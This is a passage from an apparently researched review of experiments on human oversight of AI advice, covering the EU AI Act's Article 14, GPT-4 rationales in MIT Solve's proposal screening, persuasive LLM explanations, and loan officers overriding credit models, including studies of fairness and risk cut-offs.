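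Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. The Act's separate right to an explanation matters more to loan applicants.

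Vinas and colleagues describe the Act as expecting people to validate or reject an AI's outputs. Article 14 is less strict for most systems, requiring that people be able to intervene but not that they check every result. It generally requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

The doctors in the two drug experiments could ignore the label whenever they liked, which is the most important power on Article 14's list, but they had no way to see that the label was wrong. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since planted errors affected the doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. A hospital could do more by comparing outcomes across hundreds of patients, which would reveal a false label that a single doctor is unlikely to notice.

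Article 14 does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, including many medical devices.

### Showing the model's record on similar cases

A doctor could judge a model's advice better by knowing how often it had been right about similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants saw information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, most of all when it was confident but wrong. Giving its overall accuracy, the most common approach, did not improve them. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so they apparently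 used the record without needing to know why the AI failed.

Suppose a model reads 90% of chest scans correctly, but a radiologist disagrees with it about a patient with scarred lungs. Among the 40 most similar past scans, the model was right about only 22, or 55%. This gives the radiologist a specific reason to trust their own reading, even though the model's overall accuracy suggests it is probably right. If the case later went to court, the same record would help explain why the radiologist overrode the model.

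General warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which such warnings reduced the bias that 175 university students picked up from an AI while playing clinicians who classified tissue samples. The similar-case result would be more convincing if doctors confirmed it with their own patients.

To build such a record, a hospital must decide which cases count as similar, and small groups give imprecise estimates. With 22 right out of 40, the model's true accuracy on such scans could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The hospital also needs to know the correct answer for each past case, which is easier for a tumour confirmed by biopsy than for a prediction about treatment. In the first drug experiment, patients labelled "highly sensitive" did better even though the labels were false, so a record scored by recovery would have made the AI look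 right.

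## How explanations affected the screening of funding proposals

In most of the medical trials, researchers could check answers against a known diagnosis, but a funder choosing between young projects can't check its choices this way because nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social entrepreneurs, makes such choices every year. In 2024 it worked with researchers led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington to test whether adding a written rationale to GPT-4's advice changed how people used it in the first round of screening.

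### Five criteria and a countdown

The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, and 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them. Only 72 of these people were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates, although Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, calls them experienced evaluators.

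Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, set out the design. A proposal had to meet five criteria:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The project has at least reached the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the challenge question.
4. It uses technology.
5. It is good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time reading and scoring it.

Failing any one of them meant rejection. Solve's screeners regard the first and last as subjective and the other three as objective.

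GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, guided by examples of Solve's decisions from the previous year. For each, it wrote a rationale of about 200 words and gave a percentage score for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. Lane and colleagues set the pass mark at 75% on every criterion, which let through 20 of the 48 proposals. They chose it because Solve wanted to reject more than half of its entries, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. The pass mark is a normative judgement, like the bank's 10% limit on default risk.

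Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion, or the same recommendations with rationales. Screeners had two and a half minutes per proposal, timed by a countdown. In every condition they could open an AI-written summary, so even the "no AI" condition included some AI help.

| GPT-4's verdict | Screeners who agreed without seeing it | Agreed after seeing the recommendation | Agreed after seeing the recommendation and rationale |
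|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject (28 proposals) | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |

GPT-4's recommendation without a rationale raised agreement with its rejections by about 22 points, and adding the rationale raised it by about five more. The rationale made no difference to agreement with its recommendations to pass a proposal.

### Who decided which proposals were good

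Agreement with GPT-4 measures only its influence. To judge the quality of the decisions, the researchers compared them with the views of experts who had rated all the proposals, co-author Charles Ayoubi explains in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that there were four experts.

The findings changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 version focused on how far screeners followed GPT-4 and mainly found that rationales had more influence on subjective criteria. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that screeners decided better with either bare recommendations or recommendations with rationales than with no advice, and that the rationales added no further improvement. In the 2026 version, which Wright quotes,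 bare recommendations improve decisions and recommendations with rationales do not. All three versions use the same experiment, so the less favourable finding on rationales came from new analysis, not new data. The two later versions agree that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions more than bare recommendations did. It is less settled whether rationales cancel the benefit of the advice altogether.

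A panel's opinion of an application is weak evidence that the project would succeed. The 2024 paper points out that the quality of creative work is hard to measure even after someone has put it into practice. The panel's four experts may also share tastes. If they undervalued an unusual idea, a screener who rejected it would count as correct, and the experiment would understate how many good ideas were lost. The panel's opinion is a better measure of how well screeners did their narrower job, since under the fifth criterion they had to predict whether a proposal deserved an expert's time.

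### More promising proposals lost

According to the 2026 version, rationales made screeners especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject. Screeners let fewer weak proposals through, but they also turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. Ayoubi reports that when GPT-4 wrongly rejected a good proposal, screeners overrode the recommendation 80% of the time if it came without a rationale, but only 40% if it came with one.

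Solve's outside judges read every proposal that passes screening, so they can still turn down a weak one, but they never see a proposal that the screeners reject. To avoid losing good proposals, Solve normally has two people screen each entry separately and discuss it if they disagree. But they have no disagreement to discuss when both wrongly reject a good proposal. At Ayoubi's rates, and if the two screeners' errors were independent, this would happen to 4% of good proposals with bare recommendations (0.2 × 0.2) and 36% with rationales (0.6 × 0.6).

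However, the drop from 80% to 40% in overrides of wrong rejections is probably based on very few proposals. Across all 28 of GPT-4's rejections, rationales reduced overrides by only about five points, from 40% to 35%. If rationales had no effect on overrides of correct rejections, these figures imply that about an eighth of the 28 rejections were wrong, or three or four proposals. If rationales also discouraged people from overriding correct rejections, there were even fewer. About 21 people judged each proposal in each condition, so the number of decisions is reasonable, but one or two unusually convincing rationales could have produced much of the effect.

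### Objective and subjective criteria

The 2024 analysis found that when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on an objective criterion, including a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed its advice. When it rejected one on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

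Screeners can check the application to see whether a prototype exists. They have no such test for whether a proposal is "good enough", and a rationale may be the only argument they read on that question. This would explain the difference, although the 12 points measure influence rather than error, so some of the extra rejections may have been correct.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions, all but the one with Solve's own staff. When GPT-4 had rejected a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had seen a rationale. When it had rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree with it. The first pattern suggests that screeners were checking the recommendation, though some may have already doubted it and clicked around for reasons to reject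 it. The second suggests that closer attention may not be enough to protect people from a persuasive rationale. Clicks are a crude measure of attention, however, since someone can read a whole page without clicking.

### Why people checked less

The 2026 version proposes that rationales suppress useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A screener who reads a fluent account of a proposal's faults feels they understand the proposal, and so feels less need to examine it. The 2025 version attributes the agreement to the rationales' persuasiveness and their consistency across criteria. Checking also takes effort. A path drawn through a maze is quick to check, but a screener has to go back and read the proposal to check a claim that it is poor.

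Time pressure may have contributed. Screeners took about as long in all three conditions. Reading five 200-word rationales at an ordinary pace would take roughly four minutes, which is longer than the countdown allowed. Time spent on the rationales therefore probably left less for the proposal, and screeners may have wanted to check but not had time. Lane and Boussioux link the effect to the mental load of rapid screening. The countdown was the same in every condition, so it cannot explain the difference by itself, but the effect might shrink if screeners had ten minutes.

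Neither account explains why rationales affected agreement with rejections so much more than agreement with passes. Okoone reports that the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, and to refusals being easy to defend because they commit no resources. Solve's rules also make rejections easier to justify. A proposal must meet all five criteria to pass, so a rationale for rejection only has to convince the screener that it fails one. Agreement with passes was also already 88%, which left less room for rationales to increase it.

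### Does more persuasive writing win more agreement?

If persuasive prose makes people less careful, more persuasive prose should make them even less so. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 online participants. Half predicted whether people in census records earned above a certain amount, and half predicted whether pupils would pass a course. All saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

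Accuracy was much the same in all four groups. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was only marginally significant with mild persuasion and tapered off with extreme persuasion, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would lead to more agreement. The extreme versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, and people took much longer to answer after reading them, perhaps because they were suspicious. An ordinary, coherent explanation seems to be enough to increase reliance on the model, and overselling may reverse that increase.

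In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much when the model was wrong as when it was right, which matches the Solve result. Participants chose when to answer, so the effect doesn't require a countdown. They also weren't rejecting anyone, so the ease of defending a rejection can't be the whole explanation, though it may still account for the difference between rejections and passes at Solve. However, these participants learned the right answer after every case, which Solve's screeners could not do.

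In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people reject wrong advice. Explanations were more helpful in the radiology trial, where step-by-step rationales raised doctors' accuracy.

### Pattern puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations with other kinds of support on two different tasks. The first used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In a small study, 27 participants answered alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation, given as text or a heat map. Accuracy was 37.0% when they answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer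 but rose after the explanation.

In the second study, 100 people split into separate groups solved similar puzzles. In the third, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 60% of them. The table leaves out the heat-map group and the people who worked without AI.

| Task and support | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
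|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Puzzles, probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The 57% is calculated from the two rates beside it. On the puzzles, people caught less than half as many errors with written explanations as with probabilities, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and argued that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. In August 2026 they changed the title and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

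On LSAT questions, the model's explanations helped people accept right answers and catch wrong ones, and only the group that read them scored higher than the model's own 60%. This is strong evidence against the idea that fluent text in itself stops people from checking. Unlike a funding application, however, an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it.

Better explanations may account for some of the contrast between the tasks, because GPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles. The LSAT study also had only 20 people per group and no group without AI, so it cannot establish complementarity. Even its best group corrected no more than half of the model's errors.

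### Arguing both sides

The Solve researchers suggest that a model could give reasons both for and against accepting a proposal, disclose when it is uncertain, or invite disagreement. The first idea is meant to counter the lopsided effect they found, since screeners would also see the case for a rejected proposal. The experiment did not test any of these ideas. The researchers also note that a push towards rejection could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where missing a bad case may be worse than investigating a good one.

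MIT Solve has continued to use AI in screening. It received more than 2,900 applications in 2025 and says its tool halved screening time without lowering the quality of evaluation. It also says novice reviewers benefited most, and warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

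## Loan officers who overrule a credit model

At MIT Solve, people overrode GPT-4's wrong rejections less often after reading its reasons. In a lending experiment, by contrast, loan evaluators who saw a credit model's reasons overrode it about as often as those who didn't, and their overrides were more accurate. Researchers can also judge lending decisions by whether borrowers repay or default, which is a firmer standard than an expert panel's opinion.

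### Four versions of the same advice

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had evaluators and an algorithm judge loan applications together. Each evaluator made an independent decision, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then made the final decision. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and the recommendation came either alone or with the main factors behind it. The algorithm was a conventional prediction model, not a chatbot, so evaluators who disagreed could override its recommendation but could not discuss their objections with it.

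The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, published with the study, reports that final decisions in all four conditions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone, counting both correct approvals and correct refusals. None of the four diagnosis trials compared earlier achieved this result, which is called complementarity.

Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gain came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes.

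Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 applications and an evaluator overrides it ten times. Random overrides would, on average, correct one wrong decision and reverse nine correct ones, leaving 82 right. If six of the ten overrides corrected errors, the pair would get 92 right (90 + 6 − 4). With yes-or-no decisions, the pair beats the model only if more than half of the evaluator's overrides are correct. Once an evaluator has dealt with the doubtful cases, further overrides mostly replace good advice, which fits the finding that disagreement helped up to a point and then made decisions worse.

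Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when they reached decisions differently from it, but this added disagreement did not improve decisions. For example, an evaluator who gives home ownership more weight than the algorithm does will often disagree with it, but may be wrong as often as right. The useful disagreements tended to come from what the researchers call *self-contradiction*, when the algorithm's signals about an applicant do not fit together. Evaluators were more likely to disagree in these cases, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision.

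### A contradiction in one applicant's file

Suppose a dressmaker asks for £3,000 to buy a second sewing machine. The loan officer reads the file and provisionally approves the loan. The model estimates an 18% risk of default, above the lender's limit of 10%, and recommends refusal. It lists three factors:

| Factor | What the model's data show | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 8 months | Strongly against |
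| Earlier loans | Four in six years, all repaid on time | Mildly in favour |
| Size of loan compared with yearly income | 12% | Mildly in favour |

The dressmaker has repaid four loans over six years, so her credit history can't be only eight months long. The officer checks and finds that she changed her surname eight months ago. The credit agency opened a new file under her new name, while the lender's records still showed her old loans. The main reason for refusal, her short credit history, is therefore a clerical mistake, and the officer approves the loan.

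The officer would also have approved the next applicant, a taxi driver, but the model again recommends refusal, this time because of two recent missed payments and large debts elsewhere. These reasons are consistent with each other, and the officer knows nothing that counts against them, so the officer accepts the refusal. If the officer had seen only "refuse, 18%" both times, the two recommendations would have looked the same.

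Lu similarly reports that showing the factors did not substantially raise the rate of disagreement, but helped evaluators detect inconsistencies and made their overrides more selective. They wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. This also fits the earlier finding that online workers noticed contradictions in a rationale much more often than missing steps. If the model's list had left out the dressmaker's credit history, the officer would have seen two favourable factors beside a refusal, which is odd but doesn't show where to look.

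According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing the factors increased the benefit of collaboration when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had limited information. Perhaps evaluators with limited information can't investigate a contradiction the way the dressmaker's officer did with the old records. The factors might then only make the recommendation more persuasive, as the rationales did at Solve.

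The researchers controlled what evaluators saw, but not which applications produced contradictory factors. The algorithm may have been worse at those applications, in which case any reason to check them again might have helped. A lender could still use contradictory factors as a signal, for instance by having software send every such case to a person.

### Sixty more facts about each borrower

A companion experiment also found that explanations worked best when evaluators had plenty of information. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company. According to Arizona State University's *Better together* (2025), evaluators given the small version of the data saw 12 facts, including the applicant's income, home ownership and payment history with other lenders. The large version added about 60 more, such as purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending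 on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited shopping centres or hospitals.

| Who made the decision | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company's staff, before AI | 12.8% |
| People alone, large version | 10.6% |
| AI alone, large version | 5.2% |
| People with AI and its explanations, large version | 3.1% |

With both the extra facts and the explanations, people and the AI together had about 40% fewer defaults than the AI alone. With only one of the two, they did no better than the AI alone. Lending to fewer people can also lower the default rate, but Lu and Zhang report that predictions became more accurate too.

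The researchers had expected the combination of extra facts and AI explanations to work because of a psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, analytical one. A difficult task or a good example to learn from can prompt slow thinking. The extra facts made the task harder, and the AI's explanations served as the example. Evaluators who had both began to connect the factors the AI used with others it had overlooked, and some of these connections corrected its mistakes.

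One of the AI's main factors was online gaming. Men are more likely to play than women, so the AI's decisions alone were biased by gender, and the evaluators' rethinking narrowed the gap. If the AI treated regular spending on games as a sign of spare income, for example, an evaluator who saw this could look for other signs in the file of a woman who never plays.

People don't always make lending fairer, however. In another microlending study listed on Lu's page, human evaluators favoured women, and algorithms trained on their decisions reduced the bias even without being told to be fair. Evaluators may also avoid AI explanations. Chan (2026) found in *Preference for Explainable AI* that participants playing lenders did so when their bonuses depended on repayment.

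The two experiments had different results in the other conditions. Wang and colleagues found some benefit from collaboration in all four, while Lu and Zhang found that people improved on the AI only when they had both rich information and explanations. Different measures of success might explain this. Wang and colleagues counted both correct approvals and correct refusals, while Lu and Zhang used the default rate, which leaves out applicants who were turned away but would have repaid.

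### What an officer learns in half an hour

A lender can also let an officer talk to the applicant to gather *soft information*, which is hard to record in a database, such as whether relatives would help with repayments. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers who talked to applicants made its decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them alone, without such conversations, from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards businesses for which soft information probably mattered more.

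The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns an officer to the application. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who helped prepare the application, makes the final decision, and records the reasons.

Chen and colleagues took loans approved in 2024 and compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. Officers added profit on average, mainly by changing the size of the loan. The amount they added varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. The paper reports each influence on that amount as a share of the standard deviation, and the last column of the table below converts the shares into money.

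| Influence | How the researchers detected it | Change in profit per 100,000 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Longer notes, or notes on business prospects, family support, referrals, or the reasons for lawsuits and odd cash flows | 210 to 450 yuan more |
| Conflicting incentives | Officer and borrower from the same town, remote staff who are hard to monitor, or an officer behind colleagues in loans approved | 580 to 970 yuan less |
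| Distrust of the model, or fatigue | Borrowers with other loans, requests for data the model had already used, peak hours, or working days around national holidays | 230 to 1,430 yuan less |

The benefit of soft information is small beside some of the losses. One reason, given in the researchers' slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, is that a model with 20,000 variables may already capture some of the same information indirectly. The benefit is also a correlation, and an officer who already wanted to lend more might have written a fuller note to justify it. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the money an officer saved by refusing a bad borrower or lost by refusing a good one.

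An earlier experiment on trade credit, in which a supplier lets a customer pay later, supports the idea that people help most when data are scarce. Costello, Down and Mehta gave all the lenders a machine's recommendations and gave half of them extra freedom to depart from these. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the extra freedom was associated with a larger reduction in credit risk, especially for private companies without social media accounts.

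Officers still have to recognise which of their facts the model lacks. The special issue's introduction describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on predicting demand, in which people tended to combine their own estimate with the algorithm's in a fixed proportion. They relied on the algorithm too much when they had useful information that it lacked, and too little when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that the model has no data on family support can give more weight to a promise from the applicant's brother than to another look at income.

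Some of the missing facts are ordinary. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a report on German banks, describes parents whose income had dropped during parental leave. Their adviser assumed the bank could not offer them a mortgage, until a colleague said to process the application by hand. The systems in these banks mostly follow fixed rules, but some employees didn't know whether they were working with rules or with AI, so they could hardly know what the system had left out.

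People may also improve on a model's predictions without new facts. The American platform LendingClub randomly chose some borrowers for human review after its algorithm had set their interest rates. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles. Reviewers raised interest rates, and their changes helped predict who would default better than the algorithm alone. Higher rates can cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, but a separate analysis suggested that the reviewers had mostly identified riskier borrowers. Woo and colleagues conclude that reviewers interpreted the same information differently than the algorithm did, though some of the increases may have been simple caution.

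Chatbots could make written loan applications a less useful source of soft information. In a field experiment described on Lu's page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write theirs. When 15–30% had used one, more good borrowers got loans and defaults did not rise. At 60–75%, the applications read so alike that evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to lend, and their decisions got worse. An interview might give loan officers some of the information they can no longer get from the written application.

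### Incentives and fatigue

The Zhejiang officers had reasons to approve loans that were bad for the company. Until July 2024, their performance reviews did not explicitly include loan quality, so an officer who had fallen behind colleagues could catch up by approving more loans. The company then added measures such as the default rate on loans each officer had approved in the previous 12 months. After the change, soft information added more profit and conflicting incentives did less damage.

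Distrust of the model and fatigue did more damage after the rule change than before. Officers whose performance reviews now depended on defaults may have rechecked figures that the model handled better than they did, and the extra work may have tired them. These explanations are guesses, because the rule changed on a single date and other conditions could have changed around the same time.

The measures of distrust and fatigue are also indirect. The researchers treated overrides for borrowers with loans elsewhere as a sign of distrust, because the model is better at complex cases and overriding it there is more likely to be a mistake. But an officer could do badly on a complex loan while trusting the model completely. The fatigue result has some support from an older study of an American credit union, *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018), which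 found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy. A lender that wants officers to interview applicants therefore has to give the officers enough time to think about the answers.

Telling evaluators that they are in charge may help too. In another microlending experiment described on Lu's page, a prompt that presented evaluators as the main authority led them to process information more deeply and use the AI's advice more selectively. Their decisions did not get worse, but the summary mentions no improvement.

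### Bankers with the final say over investment advice

Keeping a person in charge can affect customers even when it does not make the advice more accurate. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. A machine-learning model first produced investment advice. Bankers then saw that advice and made the final decision on what the bank would recommend. Their overrides changed the kind of advice given but did not make it worse on average, whereas those of many doctors in the earlier trials had done harm. The bankers did not, however, achieve the improvement that loan evaluators had.

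The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Customers chose their investments, received advice, and could change their choices. One group received the AI's advice, and another received the bankers' version, labelled as produced by banker and AI together. A third received the bankers' version labelled only as human advice.

Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments, and were better off financially as a result. They followed the bankers' version of the advice about equally whether or not the label mentioned AI, which suggests they did not believe that a banker and an AI made better decisions together than a banker alone. In a further online experiment, the researchers traced the effect to emotional trust in the source.

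The branch experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the bankers' names from the effect of their changes to the advice. That would have required a group that received the bankers' version labelled as AI advice, but the researchers decided that hiding the bankers' role could be unethical. Customers might have followed the joint advice partly because bankers had made it more appealing.

The advice was good enough that customers gained by following it. If it had been bad, a banker's approval could have made customers lose more, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect works "for better or worse". Customers who are reassured by the banker's involvement probably assume that the banker has caught the AI's mistakes, but the bankers in this experiment did not measurably improve its advice.

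### Replacing a risk score with two categories

Wang and colleagues improved overrides by showing evaluators more of the model's reasoning, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, improved decisions by showing less of a model's output. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications, and paid them a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. An AI model trained on past repayments scored each applicant from 0% to 100%, with higher scores for those more likely to repay.

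One group worked without AI, and another saw the exact score. Three more saw only whether the score was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. The group with the 50% cut-off did best. Its members were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the exact-score group.

Loan officers may decide better with a less precise score if they give the exact score too little weight. A perfect reasoner never would, since they could ignore any unhelpful information. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 58% chance of repaying, and an officer who has read the application puts it at 35%. If the officer averages the two, the result is 46.5%, and the officer refuses. Now suppose the officer learns only that the score is above 50%. Applicants in that category might average 75%, and averaging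 that with 35% gives 55%, so the officer approves. Grouping a borderline applicant with stronger ones raises the officer's estimate, which corrects for the too-low weight given to the score.

The position of the cut-off mattered, since the 30% and 70% versions did worse. The best cut-off is roughly the score at which someone with only the AI's score would switch from refusing to approving. Here it was 50% because a default and a wrong refusal had the same effect on the bonus. The baker's bank, with its 10% limit on default risk, would need a cut-off at a 90% chance of repayment.

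When Dreyfuss and Hoong let participants choose, more than half preferred a category or no AI to the exact score. Men gained almost four times as much from AI help as women, although both did equally well without it, and less experienced specialists gained more than experienced ones. The researchers calculate that setting each person's cut-off based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points of accuracy, but they did not test this.

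In this experiment, the participants had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the best they could do was follow its score. The 50% category closed about 40% of the gap between the exact-score group and a perfect reasoner, and the lender could have closed the rest by automating the decision.

A loan officer who interviews an applicant may hear a convincing explanation for a drop in income. That explanation might justify approving someone with a score of 49%, but not someone with a score of 5%, and the officer can't tell the two apart if the model shows only "below 50%". The German banks that HIIG studied use three categories instead of two. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who then at least knows that the case is close.

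## Fairness, profit and the reasons given to loan applicants

An accurate prediction can still depend on something a lender should not use, such as a borrower's race. Chan, the Harvard Business School economist whose lending experiment was discussed earlier, tested whether people would object to this and whether they would even want to know about it.

### A penalty for race and sex

In *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 online participants played loan officers. They saw pairs of real requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money to live on, along with each applicant's income, race, sex and family size. An AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk applicant, or override it and fund both. The lender would act on some of the responses, picked at random.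 Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid.

The plan for the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists three versions of the explanation. One described in general terms how the AI worked, another added the financial factors behind the high-risk rating, and the third also showed the contributions of race and sex. When the explanation showed that race and sex had raised the estimated risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both applicants. Chan reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not explain the change. They seem to have objected to the use of race and sex, whether or not it improved the forecast.

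In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants could choose to skip the explanation. About 80% asked for the predictions, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on loan repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, which lets people follow profitable advice without having to face how the AI arrived at it. When Chan replaced race and sex with whether the applicant's phone number was odd or even, the two pay groups skipped explanations at almost the same rate. If participants had skipped explanations only because they thought the prediction was all they needed to earn the bonus, they should have done so just as often when there was nothing uncomfortable to learn.

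Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Participants could pay a small sum to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed the biased advice for profit. Penalties averaged 13.3% of earnings and were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and sex had played a part.

The participants were not professional loan officers and had at most a dollar at stake on a loan. A real officer has more to gain from a profitable decision, but also has training, colleagues and anti-discrimination law to consider. The explanations also named race and sex, which made the problem unusually obvious. A model can penalise women without using sex as an input if it uses a *proxy*, a factor that tends to go with being a woman. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested both direct bias and proxy bias with loan applications that listed details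 such as university and occupation. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not proxy bias.

### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. It paid participants for correctly predicting whether a borrower had repaid. The AI labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that would reveal whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, and again said how much they would pay for the explanation.

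The new fact should have made the explanation more valuable. Imagine 100 borrowers who all took such a course and whom the AI labels high-risk. It labels 50 of them high-risk because of the gap, and 40 of those repay. It labels the other 50 high-risk because of heavy debts, and only 10 repay. Someone who knows about the course but not the AI's reasons gets 50 predictions right by giving the same answer for everyone. With the explanation, they can predict repayment for the first group and default for the second, and get 80 right. Someone who assumed that every gap meant a dismissal might have predicted default for both groups, in which case the explanation would not have helped them.

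Participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. Perhaps they felt they now understood the gap and had nothing more to find out. When Chan took them through the reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%. This matters for the microloan company described earlier, where evaluators beat the AI only when they had both extra facts and explanations. If a lender makes explanations optional, the officers who know most about an applicant may wrongly think they don't need them.

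### How a cost for wrong refusals moves the cut-off

The bank's 10% limit on default risk can come from profit alone. Let *p* be the chance of default, *G* the profit if the borrower repays, and *L* the loss if they default. Lending makes money on average when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means that

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a bank makes £600 on a repaid loan and loses £5,400 on a default, the cut-off is a default risk of 600/6,000, or 10%. The bank would lose an average of £300 on an applicant with a 15% risk (0.85 × £600 − 0.15 × £5,400 = −£300), so it refuses the loan.

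This calculation gives no weight to what happens to a good borrower whom the bank turns away. If the bank decides to count that harm as a cost *C*, refusing has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the rule becomes

*p* < (*G* + *C*) / (*G* + *C* + *L*)

Setting *C* at £750 raises the cut-off to 1,350/6,750, or 20%. The applicant with a 15% risk of default now gets the loan, because the expected loss of £300 is smaller than the £637.50 cost of refusing (0.85 × £750). If the bank also counted £3,000 for the harm that default does to the borrower, the cut-off would fall to about 14%, and the bank would refuse the same applicant.

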